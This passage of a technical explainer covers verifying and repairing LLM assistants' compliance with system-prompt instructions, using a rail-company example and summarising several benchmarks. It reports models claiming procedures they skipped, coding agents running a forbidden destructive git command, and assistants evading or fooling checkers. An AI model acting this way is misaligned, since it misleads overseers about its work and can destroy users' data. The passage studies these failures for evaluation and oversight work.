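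The risk of such side effects grows with the length of the list. Suppose a draft breaks $k$ of the $n$ instructions that apply. If a rewrite fixes each broken instruction with probability $r$ and breaks each of the others with probability $b$, all independently, the rewrite follows everything with probability

$$r^{k}(1-b)^{n-k}$$

The refund reply breaks two of seven instructions. With $r=0.9$ and $b=0.02$, a rewrite of it succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 56% for a rewrite of a draft that breaks two of 20.

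False alarms also send compliant replies to the rewriting model. With eight instructions and the error rates from the earlier example (3% of instructions broken, 20% of violations missed and 2% false alarms), about 39% of the replies that fail a check are compliant. Rewriting can't make these replies more compliant, and it may make them worse.

### DeCRIM: an early version of the loop

In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues built DeCRIM ("decompose, critique and refine"), a loop that rewrites responses that fail a check. Mistral 7B answers a request and splits it into a list of constraints. A judge, which the researchers call the critic, then reasons about each constraint in a separate call. If the response breaks any constraint, Mistral receives the request, its last response and the judge's feedback, and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

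The researchers used two test sets, both of which put the constraints in the user's message. RealInstruct contains the 302 real user requests whose splits they had corrected by hand, and GPT-4-Turbo scores the responses. IFEval has 541 requests with mechanical rules, and programs score the responses. The table shows how often responses met every constraint, starting with a single draft prompted with an added reminder to follow all the constraints.

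| List of constraints | Judge that guides the rewriting | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None (one draft) | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral's own | Mistral, trained as a judge | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| Correct list | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Correct list | Mistral, trained as a judge | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Correct list | GPT-4 | – | 68.2% |
| Correct list | The checker that also scores the test | 93.7% | 80.4% |

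The loop did not help when Mistral did every step itself. Mistral was poor at detecting broken constraints, with an F1 of only 21.9% in a separate test, so it rewrote good responses and left bad ones alone. Training it on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts raised that F1 to 39.5%, and the loop began to help. The gains were still small when Mistral wrote its own lists of constraints, at about 11 requests on RealInstruct and four on IFEval. The reported scores also come from whichever round did best on the test set, which slightly favours the loop.

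The gains for the trained judge with correct lists are 5.6 and 4.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives them as 7.3% and 8.0%, which are relative to the starting scores.

Rewriting had mixed effects on overall quality. Ferraz and colleagues had another model compare each revised response with its first draft. With Mistral's lists and the trained judge, the model preferred the revision in 37% of RealInstruct cases and the draft in 22%. On IFEval, it preferred the revision in 17% and the draft in 30%. It preferred the drafts more often even when IFEval's own programs guided the rewriting, which suggests that forcing a text to satisfy mechanical rules can make it worse to read.

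The researchers also tried asking for a new response after each failure instead of a rewrite. With Mistral as the judge and a correct list, rewriting did better on RealInstruct (78.5% compared with 76.5%). When the scoring checker guided the process, the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other on both test sets. A rewrite keeps most of a decent draft even if the judge wrongly reports a failure, which may be why rewriting works better with a weak judge.

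### Instruction Boosting: four ways to rewrite

In October 2025, Elder and colleagues tested rewriting, which they call Instruction Boosting, on longer lists of instructions. They used their test set ScaledIF, which they also used for their conflict score. It contains 538 requests with 2 to 10 instructions each, drawn from 26 types such as including a keyword or avoiding commas.

The researchers compared four strategies. The table shows the share of instructions that Llama 3.3 70B followed with each strategy when given ten instructions at a time. Its first drafts followed 66% of them.

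| Strategy | How it works | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and repair | A judge lists the broken instructions and the model rewrites the response once | Between 66% and 70% |
| Best of five | The model writes five rewrites and a judge picks the one that seems to follow the most instructions | 70% |
| Best of five with a perfect checker | The same, but programs pick the rewrite | 75% |
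| Separate rewrites, then a merge | The model writes one rewrite for each broken instruction, then combines them | Between 66% and 70% |

These figures measure compliance with individual instructions, and the improvement looks small to a customer. In ten responses with ten instructions each, the number of broken instructions falls from 34 to 30. If each instruction had a 70% chance of being followed and misses were independent, only about 3% of responses would follow all ten. The largest gain on lists of two instructions was 7 points, for Mixtral 8x22B.

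The judge often picked the wrong rewrite, which lost half of the possible gain. The judge, also Llama 3.3 70B, assessed 73% of instructions correctly. This is a weak result, because a judge that approved everything would have been correct on 66% of the instructions in the first drafts for lists of ten. Programs can check all the instructions in ScaledIF, so Elder and colleagues suggest replacing the judge with programs. The earlier results from NSVIF support this suggestion.

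The judge was also poorly set up. Its prompt covers all the instructions in one call and requires each yes or no to come before the explanation, so the judge can't reason before answering. The study therefore doesn't show how well rewriting would work with separate checks.

Even 75% may not be the limit, because the perfect checker only chose among five finished rewrites. A company with reliable programs could also tell the model which instructions the draft had broken.

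#### Why separate rewrites are hard to merge

Rewriting the response separately for each violation and then merging the rewrites used much more computing than a single repair and added little. The refund reply illustrates a possible reason. One rewrite would remove the promise and another would add the bank details, but each would leave the other violation in place. The merging model has to keep both the deletion and the addition, and if it simply combines sentences from the two rewrites, the promise returns.

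Merging gets harder when a repair affects the whole reply. A rewrite that cuts the reply to 120 words has no single sentence that the model can copy into another version. Ferraz and colleagues reject merging in DeCRIM because a length or style constraint applies to the entire text. The company can still run the checks separately and then give all the violations to one rewriting call.

#### Responses that stop answering the question

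A rewrite can satisfy every instruction but no longer answer the request. Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether each response was still related to the user's query. With ten instructions, 20 of the 538 first drafts failed this test, and the researchers left them out of the results. Rewriting caused another 7 (1.3%) to fail. It caused no failures with two or four instructions, 6 with six, and 3 with eight.

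Seven is probably an underestimate, because a response can be related to a query without answering it. The rail company's list also lacks a check that the reply answers the customer's question. If a customer asks how much luggage she can bring, the reply "Thank you for your message. How can I help?" follows every instruction that applies. The company should therefore add this check, even though the system prompt never states such an obvious requirement.

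### What to tell the rewriting model

Su and colleagues tested whether telling a model which instruction it broke helps it fix the response. They chose nine tasks from their benchmark that GPT-4.1 had failed, each with 2 to 10 instructions, and had GPT-4.1 try again using feedback from NSVIF. When the feedback identified the violation, all nine responses passed in fewer than five rounds, and five passed in fewer than three. Instructions about total word count and tone took the most attempts to satisfy.

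The researchers then told GPT-4.1 only that its response had failed. Five tasks still passed in fewer than three rounds, but one took 11, and three had not passed after 15. So the specific feedback mainly helped with the harder tasks. With only nine tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but one would expect it, because a model told only that its refund reply failed might rewrite the apology and keep the promise.

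By contrast, Elder and colleagues found slightly lower compliance when they added the judge's explanations to the repair prompt than with detect and repair alone. Both versions of their prompt already listed the broken instructions, so they tested only whether adding an explanation helps. Their result is compatible with that of Su and colleagues, who tested whether it helps to tell the model which instruction it broke.

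The explanations came from a judge that was wrong about 27% of instructions. If the judge wrongly decides that a response lacks a keyword, it will give reasons for that decision, and the rewriting model may change something that was fine. A finding from a program, such as "The reply has 143 words and the limit is 120" or "Bank details are missing", is more reliable.

For a violation that only a judge can detect, the company could quote the exact sentence the judge objected to in its feedback to the rewriting model. In the refund reply, this would be "You will have your money back within ten working days." A person or a program can confirm that the sentence is in the draft, and the quote identifies what the rewriting model should change. Neither study tested this kind of feedback.

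IBM's repair prompt also instructs the model to make only necessary changes and not to break any instruction the response already follows. The rail company could make this more concrete by listing the instructions that passed, so that a prompt to shorten the reply also includes the requirement to keep all five documents.

### Why the same checker should not guide and score the rewriting

If a loop rewrites a reply until a checker approves it, every final reply passes that checker, even if it still breaks an instruction. Suppose the rail company's assistant breaks 3% of its instructions, and the checker consistently misses a fifth of those violations. Even if the rewriting model fixes every violation the checker detects and causes no new ones, 0.6% of instructions stay broken ($0.03\times0.20$). With 20 instructions, all the final replies pass the check, but only about 89% of them follow every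 instruction ($0.994^{20}$).

Rewriting can widen this gap, because each round gives the model another chance to find wording that the checker wrongly accepts. If a judge rejects "You will have your money back", the model might try "Your refund is on its way" and then "The amount will appear in your account". All three promise a refund, but the loop ends as soon as the judge misses one.

DeCRIM's highest score on RealInstruct was 93.7%, with GPT-4-Turbo both guiding the rewriting and scoring the results. Ferraz and colleagues call this setting an unrealistic upper bound, but the score may overstate even what Mistral could do with perfect feedback, because GPT-4-Turbo agreed only moderately with people about which constraints the responses met. Its F1 for detecting broken constraints was 65.5%.

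Vicuna 7B, a weaker model, showed the same pattern. On RealInstruct, where GPT-4-Turbo both guided the rewriting and scored the results, Vicuna's full compliance rose from 57.6% to 91.7%, eliminating 80% of its failures. On IFEval, where programs did both jobs, it rose from 36.0% to 47.0%, eliminating only 17%. Part of the difference must come from IFEval's harder rules, and we can't tell from the scores how much comes from GPT-4-Turbo approving its own corrections.

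The trained judge isn't fully independent either, since it learned from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. With Mistral's own lists, it raised the score by 3.7 points when GPT-4-Turbo did the scoring, but by only 0.7 points on IFEval, where programs did. The researchers say the gain was smaller because IFEval's constraints are unlike those in the judge's training data.

NSVIF's nine successes were also counted using its own verdicts. It sometimes misses violations, and it checked several versions of each response, so it had several chances to approve a faulty one. Most of the nine repairs are probably genuine, but a person would have to read the final texts to confirm that.

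Using one program for both jobs is safe if the program captures the whole rule, as with a word count. It is less safe for the document check, because a model told that "bank details" is missing could pass the check by writing "We do not need your bank details yet".

To measure the effect of rewriting, the rail company should have people label a random sample of replies from before and after the rewriting step, including some that passed the first time. Using a second model to label them is cheaper, but it may share many of the first model's mistakes and so also overstate the improvement.

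### Newer models with perfect feedback

The open-weight models in the IBM study were mostly from 2024, and Mistral 7B was older. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 models, some much newer. Each model wrote a first draft and could revise it up to eight times. Programs checked every draft and reported every remaining violation to the model, so checking errors couldn't explain a failure.

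The researchers used three groups of 480 tasks. The first required an exact word count and certain words or phrases, much like the rail company's short reply that must still list five documents. The second required particular words, sometimes in set positions. The third required a set number of sentences and also banned certain words or limited sentence length. The table shows the share of tasks in which the first draft or a later one met every requirement.

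| Model | Exact length | Required words | Sentence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% | 54.8% | 97.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

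Mechanical rules are close to a solved problem for the two best models when a program supplies the feedback. The small gains in the 2024 and 2025 studies are therefore a poor guide to what a company could now achieve on instructions such as word limits. The results don't extend to instructions about courtesy or implied promises, because no program can give exact feedback on those. The scores also measure only compliance with the rules, so a badly written response could still pass.

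Other models often failed even when they were told exactly what was wrong, and size was a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B was far better at meeting exact length requirements than Qwen3 32B, which is four times as large. Better first drafts don't explain such gaps. When Jiang and colleagues had two models revise the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B eventually succeeded on 84.6% of them and Qwen3 14B itself on 15.8%.

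Some models barely change a text's length when asked for a small adjustment. Researchers asked models to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by various numbers of words. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request they tried between cutting 10 words and adding 20. A model that writes well may not edit well, so a company should test its rewriting model on failed replies from its own system.

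Detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a repair in more complicated tasks either. *CCTU* (2026) tests models that use software tools under several constraints and tells them in detail which constraints they violated. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, every other model corrected less than 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. Extra reasoning helped some models and hurt others, apparently by making the latter more committed to a wrong approach. Correcting a tool call also differs from correcting a draft because some actions can't be undone.

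### When to stop rewriting

Each round makes the customer wait for another rewrite and another set of checks. If a rewrite takes 2 seconds and the parallel checks take 1.5, three rounds add 10.5 seconds. The software therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds, and it can often detect before reaching that limit that more rewrites are unlikely to work.

Models that fail tend to repeat themselves. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 85% of the runs that failed to reach an exact length contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and 55% ended with three identical drafts in a row. Among runs that hadn't succeeded after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers allowed for how far each draft was from its target.

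Clearing the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation helps only a little. The researchers took runs in which Llama 3.1 8B had repeated itself and continued each one twice, once with the history and once without. Removing the history increased how often the next draft was new by 42 percentage points, but raised final success by only 11 points, to 22%. For GLM-4 9B, new drafts increased by 49 points and final success by 5 points, to 8%. On the other two groups of tasks, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more common.

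A company can have its software stop at the first repeated draft. In this Python outline, `check_all` runs every check and returns the broken instructions:

```python
def repair(conversation, draft, max_rewrites=3):
    seen = set()
    for attempt in range(max_rewrites + 1):
        broken = check_all(conversation, draft)
        if not broken:
            return draft
        if draft in seen or attempt == max_rewrites:
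            break
        seen.add(draft)
        draft = rewrite(conversation, draft, broken)
    return hand_over(conversation)
```

The `hand_over` function could pass the case to an employee or to a different model. A different model seems more promising than a cleared history because Llama 3.1 8B revised other models' first drafts well. However, the researchers didn't test Llama on drafts that another model was already stuck on.

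If the assistant keeps breaking the same instruction, the company can change the prompt instead of repairing every reply. *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes a system that automates this. The system separates the main task from the constraints, scores a response on each constraint, and uses the scores to decide how to edit the constraints before the model tries again. For instruction 4, an edit might put the five documents in a numbered list and tell the assistant to copy it in full. The company would have to check that the new wording still means the same thing and update the checkers to match. One good edit could prevent the missing bank details in many later replies, so those customers wouldn't have to wait for a rewrite.

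## Checking actions and whole conversations

Suppose a customer asks the rail assistant when her train leaves, and it correctly replies, "Your train leaves at 14:05." Instruction 5 requires the assistant to look up the booking before stating a departure time, but the reply doesn't show whether it did. The assistant could have guessed or copied the time from an old timetable, and doing the same for the next customer may produce a wrong time.

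System prompts contain instructions about the response, about the steps that the assistant takes, and about the conversation as a whole. A checker needs a different record for each:

| What the instruction concerns | Example | What the checker has to see |
|---|---|---|
| The response | Use at most 120 words | The draft, and the customer's messages if the instruction has a condition |
| The steps taken | Look up the booking before stating a departure time | A log of the assistant's tool calls, with their order, inputs and results |
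| The whole conversation | Do not ask for a document that the customer has already sent | All the earlier turns |

A tool call is a request from the model for other software to do something, such as search the booking database. The rail company's prompt doesn't include the last example, but many prompts have something like it. For instance, Carlos the duck must keep his backstory secret until the user types an exact phrase, so a checker has to search every earlier message for that phrase.

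The log should come from the software that runs the tools, not from the assistant's own account of what it did. A short program can then check instruction 5:

```python
def looked_up(log, booking):
    return any(call["tool"] == "look_up_booking"
               and call["booking"] == booking
               and call["succeeded"]
               for call in log)
```

The second condition rules out looking up another customer's booking, and the third rules out a look-up that timed out. The company also has to decide how long a look-up stays valid, because a time retrieved at the start of a long conversation may be out of date by the end. A separate check compares the time in the reply with the time in the database, since the assistant could look up the booking and then misstate the result.

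### Whether models take the steps they promise

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models said about their method with what they did. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. They could read the files one at a time or use a batch tool that handled them all at once. Shin defines the compliance gap as

$$\text{gap}=\text{share of sessions that claim compliance}-\text{share of sessions that comply}$$

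and takes the first share from the model's text and the second from the log. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest possible gap, because it agreed to the procedure in all ten of its default sessions and bypassed it in all ten.

The paper's main result is that all six models had a compliance rate of 0% by default. But the default request was only "check these files", so a model that used a batch tool may not have broken any instruction. The table shows how much the rate depended on the wording and the task. The first three columns give the share of files that the models read individually, and the last two come from different tasks.

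| Model | "Check these files" | With a deadline tomorrow | "Do NOT batch read" | Mask personal data before analysis | Record a reason for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% | 93% | 8% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 30% | 10% | 4% | 92% |
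| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 88% |

Four of the six models mostly obeyed an explicit ban on batch reading. Mentioning a deadline raised the average rate more than the ban did (75% compared with 66%), though a deadline doesn't specify a method and would seem to favour the batch tool. Each of these figures comes from only ten sessions, so the differences between wordings are weak evidence that one works better than another.

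The masking task is better evidence that models skip steps, because it had no batch tool that might encourage skipping. In 96% of sessions, the models still failed to scan for personal data and mask it before the analysis. Shin attributes the contrast with the last column to training, since people who rate responses can see a recorded reason and tend to like it, but can't see whether the model masked the data first. This is plausible, but Shin did not vary how the models were trained, and five kinds of task are too few to rule out other differences between the tasks as the cause.

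Shin also claims to prove that such training makes a gap inevitable. If the reward depends only on the text, a model that takes a shortcut can earn the same reward as one that follows the procedure. Equal rewards allow shortcuts but don't encourage them, so the proof also assumes that models favour steps that take less effort.

The results on detecting the gap are more useful to the rail company. Nine people read only the text from 29 sessions, 15 of which complied with the instruction. The majority did not correctly identify any of the 15. Six language models did the same task and were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A better judge might find more clues in the text, but "Your train leaves at 14:05" contains none, so the company needs the log.

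Two smaller experiments suggest ways to fix a skipped step. In one, a single message correcting the model partway through restored compliance in all 30 sessions that used the default request. The rail company's software could likewise respond to a missing look-up by telling the assistant to make it and then revise the draft. In the other, Shin varied where the instruction appeared, and models complied 26% of the time when it was in a tool's description and 65% when Shin repeated it. The models are all at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently.

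### Coding tasks with dozens of instructions

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps coding agents take. It was published four months before Shin nevertheless wrote that no earlier benchmark measured whether a model followed a prescribed procedure. The benchmark's 217 tasks run inside three commercial coding tools, Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. The instructions come from the system prompt, the user's requests, rule files stored with the code, saved notes from earlier work, and descriptions of the available tools. Some reach the model through reminders that the user never sees.

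To find all these instructions, the researchers ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 on each task 16 times and logged everything the model received and did. GPT-5.1 then proposed yes-or-no checks from each log and merged the lists, and people reviewed the result. The benchmark has 7,098 checks, or about 33 per task. Two annotators audited a sample and found over 95% of the checks clear, grounded in the evidence and free of duplicates or conflicts. Most of the faults involved tool descriptions and multi-step workflows. Checks on system prompt instructions were among the most reliable, because those instructions were explicit.

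Three judges then assessed eight other models on every check that applied. The models passed an average of 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks in a task, but passed all of them in only 9.7% to 28.1% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on both measures.

That gap is wide, though much narrower than it would be if misses were independent. If Opus 4.5 had an independent 85.6% chance of passing each of 33 checks, it would pass them all in about 0.6% of tasks. Some checks don't apply to every run, but even with 20 checks the figure would be only 4% or 5%. The actual rate is 28.1%, so the model's misses cluster heavily in certain tasks, far more than in *ComplexIF*. A company that deploys a coding agent could learn a lot by identifying those tasks.

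Compliance also varied with the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied fully in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code but 4.4% in Kilo, although the mix of tasks may differ between them. Most models also complied fully less often on tasks that took more turns. A company that moves the same model and prompt to a new tool should measure compliance again.

Ding and colleagues also gave four models a list of the checks they had failed and let them try again. Full compliance rose by 7 to 17 percentage points, though more than half of the tasks still failed. The same checks supplied the feedback and scored the second attempt, which may overstate the gains.

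Judging such logs is harder than judging a short reply. The researchers shortened long tool outputs before the judges read them, which saves money but could remove evidence needed for a check. Unshortened logs can be very long, and Peng and colleagues found that judges lost accuracy on long coding records when they had to rule on several requirements at once.

### Instructions that must hold for fifty turns

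An assistant can also follow an instruction at first and later stop following it. *ComplexIF* found no detectable difference between four and ten turns, but *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of 50 turns. The researchers collected 1,446 instructions, such as avoiding all pronouns, from real chats and removed those that models follow without being told and those on which judges often disagreed. Each of 200 simulated users, all with different backgrounds, asked 50 everyday questions. The researchers ran each set of questions under seven schedules for giving the instructions, for a total of 1,400 conversations.

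After each turn, a judge model (GPT-OSS-120B) checked the response separately against each instruction then in force. A turn succeeded only if the response followed all of them. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last, both on average across eleven models and for the best model.

| When the user gives the instructions | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
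|---|---|---|
| One, in the first turn | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three, in the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| A random mix of additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The third row overstates the effect of conversation length because it compares a first turn with one instruction to a last turn with three. But adding instructions one at a time does seem to make them harder to follow. Once models had all three, they did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

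When a new instruction replaced an old one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level and then fell again, often faster than before. This suggests that models follow recent instructions best, so repeating important lines of the system prompt late in a conversation might help. But the benchmark didn't test such reminders, and those in Kruthof's study helped only some models.

The judge was much better at spotting violations than at recognising compliance. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on answers that other models had written either to follow an instruction or to break it. It missed less than 1% of the violations but wrongly flagged 11.5% of the compliant answers. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would fail about 31% of turns that followed all of three instructions. The accuracy scores are therefore probably too low, but the declines are more trustworthy because the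 same judge assessed every turn. The judge may also miss more violations in ordinary answers than it did in this test, since answers written to break an instruction tend to break it blatantly.

All the instructions came from the user. When a conversation grew too long for a model's memory, the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which could include the instruction. A system prompt normally stays in place, so it wouldn't be lost this way. Lost messages can't explain the whole decline, though. In the random mix, every active instruction appeared within the previous 15 turns, and accuracy still fell by 27%. Some drift is therefore likely with system prompts too, but the amount could be quite different.

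The benchmark covers instructions that apply to each response separately. It has no instructions that span multiple turns, such as not asking for the same document twice.

### When the check has to come first

A company can discard a draft that fails a check, but it cannot do the same with a message it has sent or money it has paid. Suppose the rail company gives its assistant a tool that issues refunds, with the instruction "Issue a refund only after an employee has approved the claim." The software has to hold the tool call until it has confirmed the approval. A booking look-up changes nothing, so the company can check it later, along with the draft.

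Ding and colleagues tested coding agents on 32 extra cases in which two instructions conflicted. In some of these, the system prompt forbade `git reset --hard`, a command that can permanently destroy unsaved work, and the user asked for it. Six of the eight models never ran the command. Doubao-Seed-1.8 ran it in 75% of these cases and ChatGLM-4.6 in all of them. ChatGLM-4.6 took sensible-looking precautions first, such as checking the state of the files, but still ran the command. A checker that read the log afterwards would have found the violation too late to prevent it, but a program between the model and the computer could have blocked the command.

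Checking actions first means that some valid ones will also be refused. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this trade-off for agents' terminal commands. The test set has 1,986 valid commands and four times as many invalid ones, divided equally among missing programs, broken syntax, and two kinds of made-up option. An option is a setting, such as `--hard`, that changes what a command does.

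| What the verifier checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| The program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| The program exists and the syntax is valid | 50.0% | 0% |
| Also options written as whole words | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Also short options, except ambiguous ones | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| Also ambiguous options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

The first two checks refuse no valid commands because they query the computer itself. The others compare each option with a list taken from the program's help pages, and they refuse a valid command only when one of its options is missing from that list. Skipping ambiguous options did not reduce the number of invalid commands caught, but only because none of the invalid commands in the test had such an option. The 50% in the second row also depends on the test, since half of the invalid commands had exactly the faults that the first two checks detect.

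The best setting depends on how often the agent makes mistakes. Suppose it issues 1,000 commands, of which 20 are invalid, with the same mix of errors as in the test. The fourth row's verifier would catch 19 of them and refuse about 69 valid commands. The second row's would catch 10 and refuse no valid commands. Althoubi proposes using both, so that checks with certain results block a command and those with doubtful results only produce a warning. That suits an agent that can read the warning and correct itself. A person should probably review a doubtful refund before the agent issues it.

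The same study tested edits to computer code, which can land in the wrong place without an error message. When an agent identified the text to change by line number, and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit damaged the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced were much safer. A strict version of this method, which refused any uncertain match, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials but completed only 51% of single edits to altered files. A looser version completed 98% but put 2.3% of edits in the wrong place.

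The rail company could apply the same idea to refunds. A call to refund "the second booking on the list" refunds the wrong journey if the list changes. If the call instead includes the booking reference, date and amount, a program can compare all three with the database and reject the call if any differs.

These checks show only that an action will do what it specifies, not that the system prompt allows it. `git reset --hard` would pass every row of the table even if the prompt forbade it. The company needs a separate check for permission, such as a list of forbidden commands or the approval record for a refund. Althoubi's study also can't show how many mistakes such a verifier would catch in practice, because its invalid commands were artificial and it included only 42 commands written by a model, all of them valid.

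### How many checks a conversation needs

If the company checked every instruction at every step, the number of checks would grow quickly. Suppose a conversation has ten replies and the assistant makes three tool calls before each one. That makes 40 steps, so checking eight instructions at each step would take 320 checks.

Most of those checks would be pointless, because a booking look-up can't be discourteous or exceed 120 words. If instruction $i$ applies at $a_i$ of the $T$ steps, the number of checks needed is

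$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\;\le\;nT$$

Six of the rail company's instructions need checking on each of the ten replies, which makes 60 checks. If two replies answer questions about refunds and three state a departure time, instructions 4 and 5 add five more. A judge also has to decide whether each of the ten customer messages asks about refunds, which brings the total to 75.

Fewer checks also mean fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per check, with independent errors, 65 checks would flag at least one violation in about 73% of fully compliant conversations, and 320 checks would flag nearly all of them. But if the judge wrongly decides that a message isn't about refunds, the list of documents goes unchecked.

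The company should record how often each instruction applies as well as how often the assistant follows it. Ding and colleagues leave out conditional checks that a run never triggers, and they acknowledge that an agent could score well by avoiding the triggers. The rail assistant could avoid triggering instruction 5 by telling customers that their train leaves "in the afternoon". Its compliance would look perfect, but a sudden drop in the number of replies that state a time would reveal the problem.

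The timing of a check affects its cost as well. If each step adds $L$ tokens and a judge rereads the whole record at every step, one instruction requires

$$L\,(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{L\,T(T+1)}{2}\ \text{tokens}$$

If a judge rereads the whole record after each of 40 steps of 500 tokens, it reads 410,000 tokens in total, compared with 20,000 for a single reading at the end. To reduce this, the company can reserve immediate checks for replies and for actions it can't undo, and give each judge only the part of the record it needs.

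To check instructions about the whole conversation, software can keep a short list of established facts, such as "proof of payment received in turn 6". It can then use the list, instead of rereading the conversation, to check whether a draft asks for that document again. A wrong entry would affect every later check that uses it, so each entry should point to the message that supports it.

Some instructions can't be judged until the conversation is over. The assistant could break a ban on promising refunds in any reply, so the checker has to check every one. But if the instruction is to offer the customer a written summary before the conversation ends, an assistant that hasn't done so by the third turn can still comply. If the list of instructions doesn't record that deadline, the checker will report a violation in every turn until the assistant makes the offer, and a rewriting model may add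 the offer to the first reply.
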